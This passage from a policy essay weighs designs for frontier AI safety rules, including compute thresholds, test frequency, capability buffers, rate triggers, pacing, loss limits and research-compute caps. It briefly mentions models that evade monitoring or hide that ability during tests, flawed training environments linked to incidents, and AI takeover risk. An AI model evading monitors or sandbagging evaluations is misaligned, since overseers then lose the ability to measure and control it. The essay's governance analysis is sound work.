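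Deciding what is "proportionate" still requires a forecast, because the developer has to judge which dangerous abilities a model might have before the model exists. This is easier than predicting a date years ahead, since it concerns only one training run, but compute is no longer a reliable guide to a model's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining consistently produced stronger models. Developers now also rely heavily on other methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models.

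Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule requiring safeguards only for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California and New York use, could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

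The rule is a small burden when developers already know how to build the safeguard, as with filters for dangerous biology questions. At worst, a company has the safeguard ready too early. The burden is much larger when nobody knows how to build it. If a company had to be able to stop the most capable state hackers before training any model worth stealing, it would have to put off training such models, and nobody could say for how long. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. That argument applies equally here.

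### More frequent tests

More frequent tests shorten the time a jump can go unnoticed. In the earlier example, a company tested every three months, took six months to build its safeguards, and needed a buffer of 11.25 points. Monthly tests would reduce the buffer to 8.75 points, and continuous tests to 7.5. The company would need the remaining 7.5 points because models keep improving while it builds the safeguards, so the buffer would still depend on a forecast of how fast they improve.

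The timing of tests also matters. In June 2026, Amodei called for binding American regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with technical tests for frontier models like those for aircraft. An aircraft is dangerous mainly once it carries passengers, but an AI model can speed up AI research, or be stolen, before its developer releases it. Anthropic's charts show internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A test required only before release would not yet have applied to any of these internal models. Tests during training would give even earlier warning, but they can't measure abilities that a model gains only from later reinforcement learning.

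Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 2% chance of wrongly indicating danger, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 8% with four tests and 22% with twelve. Companies could respond by making each test less sensitive, but the tests would then be more likely to miss real danger.

A more basic problem is that repeating a test doesn't help once models pass it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that by early 2026 it had become much harder to use benchmark scores as evidence of what models couldn't do. Even METR's time horizon tests were running out of tasks that the best models failed. A company that runs such tests every week learns only that it can't rule out the danger. Harder tests take a long time to build, so someone has to predict which ones the company will need.

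### Buffers sized for a jump

A company can also set its buffer for a plausible jump instead of the average trend. The simplest way is to add the jump to the earlier formula:

buffer ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + lead time) + largest plausible jump

The last term could be estimated from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the model gained about 8 points over Anthropic's previous model in two months, when the earlier trend would have given about 2.6. Adding the extra 5.4 points would raise the 11.25-point buffer to 16.65.

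But someone who plans for the largest jump so far is predicting that no larger one will come. By the earlier reasoning about records, if jumps are independent draws from one distribution, the fourth has a 1 in 4 chance of being the largest yet, whatever the distribution. If the distribution has a heavy tail, that jump could be much larger than the previous three.

The forecasting example with random jumps shows what extra protection costs. In it, models gain 10 points a year steadily and another 10 points in each jump, and jumps come once every two years on average. Suppose again that nine months can pass before the safeguards are ready, and that no jump carries a model past the trigger itself:

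| Buffer | Jumps it can absorb | Chance that the safeguards are late | Time the safeguards wait unused at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.25 points | 0 | 31% | none |
| 18 points | 1 | 5.5% | 5 months |
| 28 points | 2 | 0.7% | 13 months |

A buffer based on the average trend fails almost a third of the time. Allowing for one jump removes most of that risk but means being ready about five months earlier than necessary. That is worthwhile if the safeguard is a filter. If the trigger halts training instead, the company loses five months of progress and has a strong reason to argue that the jump was never plausible.

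### Triggers on the measured rate

A trigger on the rate of progress requires action when models improve faster than some multiple of the usual pace. Part of Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold works this way. Such a trigger keeps developers from relying on a safety buffer based on a rate of progress that no longer holds. It doesn't require an estimate of where danger begins, but its baseline is still a forecast of what progress would have been without the acceleration.

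Its main weakness is delay. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. An analyst who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm has to wait until models are about 7 points above the old trend, which takes between five and six months. If safeguards take another six months, models will have gained about 29 points between the speed-up and the time the safeguards are ready.

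Real delays have been longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, but uses data that run to at least November 2025, nineteen months later. Cotra and Denain reported the February 2026 break in OpenAI's loss in late November, two days after OpenAI published the data. OpenAI could have noticed it much sooner. A rate trigger is therefore far more useful to a company or its auditors than to a regulator who relies on published figures.

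Analysts also have to decide where the old trend ends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's progress became 1.86 times as fast if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. A trigger set at double the usual rate would have fired only on the second estimate. The higher figure comes mostly from a single model, Mythos Preview, so it may reflect a level jump instead of a trend break.

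### Pacing and the White House accord

The remaining design makes development wait for safety work. Developers set a level that no model may pass until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, and then they set the next one. They don't have to forecast how long developing that oversight will take, so the buffer formula no longer includes lead time. With monthly tests and progress of 15 points a year, a model could pass the limit by at most 1.25 points before a test detected it, unless there was a jump.

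Proposals to slow AI development deliberately, often called pacing, gained support in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from that summer in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down together. The German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that the essay left open how to measure the pace.

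Amodei has also proposed a holding period, under which a company would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar rule with a wait of perhaps nine months. This works well against a trend break and requires no forecast of the rate of progress, because researchers have the same nine months to study each model however fast progress becomes. The models that help with research would be about 11 points behind the best ones if progress ran at 15 points a year, and 22.5 points behind at 30 points a year. But the new model still exists during the wait, so someone could steal it, and auditors would have to distinguish AI research from other work.

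The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six AI companies, is much weaker than any of these proposals. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are both internal and external, and that the government was considering making the framework binding. For now it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

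The reported commitments cover how companies check their own work and don't limit how capable a model may become. By themselves, they would do little against a sudden jump in capability, though outside auditors could help enforce a limit if companies agreed on one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that connection in November. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said the companies had agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing the use of perplexity could help with this.

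### Pachocki's proposal for limits on loss

Altman was commenting on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's restatement, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

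Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run before it passed the limit. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes.

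A limit on loss would also remove the need to predict a date. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate of 0.156 a year that METR measured for 2026, but almost three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. A limit set at 0.70 would apply when a model reached that loss, even if a forecaster had badly misjudged the rate.

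Choosing a limit of 0.70 still requires a forecast of what models can do at that loss. In response to OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues' experiments support this objection, since they could identify the loss at which an ability starts only after models had gained it. If the dangerous ability appears at 0.73, a developer could obey the limit and still build a dangerous model.

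The milestone also needs a precise definition, or each company can declare that it has succeeded whenever the limit becomes inconvenient. But if nobody knows how to reach the milestone, the limit becomes an indefinite halt, and companies will be under pressure to rewrite it.

### GPT-4o, o3 and Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's first objection is the one mentioned earlier, that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. His best example uses OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, both report the figures. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and not from Epoch AI's public index. The last two columns show the effect of two limits invented for this comparison:

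| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Loss may not fall below 0.89 | AECI may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | allowed | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed | stopped |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | allowed | stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | stopped | allowed |

GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by about five weeks of progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's ability but not the upper bound that a limit needs.

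*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) had given a similar warning about laws. Governments were assuming that larger pretraining runs were the way to stronger AI just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argues that changes to the training method could worsen a model's loss without making the finished model weaker, so a company would give up almost nothing by avoiding the limit. For example, it might move some programming data from pretraining to a later stage. A common limit of 0.70 would also mean something different at every company unless they all used the same test text, which they would then have to keep out of their training data.

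The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic says that it trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and that it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is serious, but it comes from a competitor whose models a loss limit would also restrict.

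Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The limit could then cause a jump itself. Suppose developers wait six months, during which efficiency improves at threefold a year and companies keep buying chips at the usual rate. If effective compute grows at the fifteenfold annual rate given earlier, the first run after the limit lifts could use about 3.9 times as much as the last one before it. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits would reduce this danger if each limit were only slightly higher than the last.

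None of these objections defeats Pachocki's actual proposal, because it covers loss "and other measurements". In the table, the two limits together would have stopped every model except GPT-4o. Combining measures prevents a company from avoiding the limits through improvements that one measure misses, but it also causes more false alarms.

### Kaplan's alternative

On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan named three measures to use along with loss: the finished model's score on a capability index such as the ECI; how well the model can evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that outsiders can't use.

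These measures are better than loss alone because they cover the finished model and two of the abilities that worry safety researchers most. But they lack some of the advantages of loss. A company learns the finished model's score only after training it, so it has to predict whether a planned run will stay below the limit. An index can also miss sudden gains, as the burst of proofs in 2026 suggests, and the effect of AI on the speed of research is hard to estimate even with confidential data. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide this ability when tested for it.

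Anthropic has also slowed down without an agreed metric. According to Faisal, it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. A company that delays voluntarily can respond to evidence that no index captures, but outsiders can't predict when it will delay and can't hold it to a promise.

### Limits on research effort and on risk

A limit on research effort does not require measuring AI capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors check the figures, and companies then shift most of their computing power away from improving AI. In their example, research to improve AI takes 64% of a company's computing power, and they suggest capping it at 15%.

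The cap's effect is hard to predict. If progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, as Cotra assumed for Anthropic, cutting the share from 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 48% of its previous pace. If progress depended on computing power alone, it would slow to 23%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to build a more lasting system. A newly discovered method could still produce a jump under the cap.

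Auditors would also need to know which work counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than miss work that does improve AI. This broad definition makes evasion harder but also restricts some useful products and safety research.

Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term system would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government might, for example, require each company to keep its risk of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A constant risk at that limit would add up to about 11% over a year. A company could advance quickly if it made a strong safety case, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But estimating risk is the most demanding forecast that any of these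 designs requires, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to government incompetence or malice because the estimates are subjective.

### Why rules still need forecasts

A rule that uses no forecasts can respond only after a test finds the dangerous ability. If tests are monthly and the safeguard takes nine months to build, people could be unprotected for up to ten months. The company could instead halt development for those nine months, which is safe if everyone stops but very expensive. With a forecast, the company can start building the safeguard earlier. If the ability then arrives three months before the forecast date, the company has to halt for three months instead of nine.

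Forecasts can also help decide what to do first, even when their errors are large. Suppose a company can start only one of two equally expensive safeguards this year, and being late with either would be equally harmful. It estimates a 10% to 30% chance of needing the first within a year and a 1% to 3% chance of needing the second. Each range spans a factor of three, but the company should still start with the first. If the ranges overlapped, the forecast would be much less useful.

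Deciding whether to start at all often requires even less precision. If starting an unneeded safeguard would waste $10 million and starting a needed one late would cause $1 billion in damage, then starting now is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above about 1%, so the company doesn't have to know whether that chance is 5% or 50%.

All five designs still use a forecast, but most replace a date several years away with an easier question, such as what one more training run could add. The holding period for new models comes closest to avoiding forecasts, though it still requires a judgement about how long researchers need to study a model. It also protects against only one danger, the use of poorly understood models to build their successors.

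The best argument against using forecasts in safety rules is that companies can use them to delay safeguards, as they could have done with the plateau Ge and colleagues predicted. A regulator can limit this risk by letting forecasts bring work forward but never push it back. A company would start a safeguard on the date its forecast implied or when models passed a fixed trigger, whichever came first. If the forecast date was too early, the company would spend money sooner than necessary, but if it was too late, the company would still have to start when models passed the trigger.
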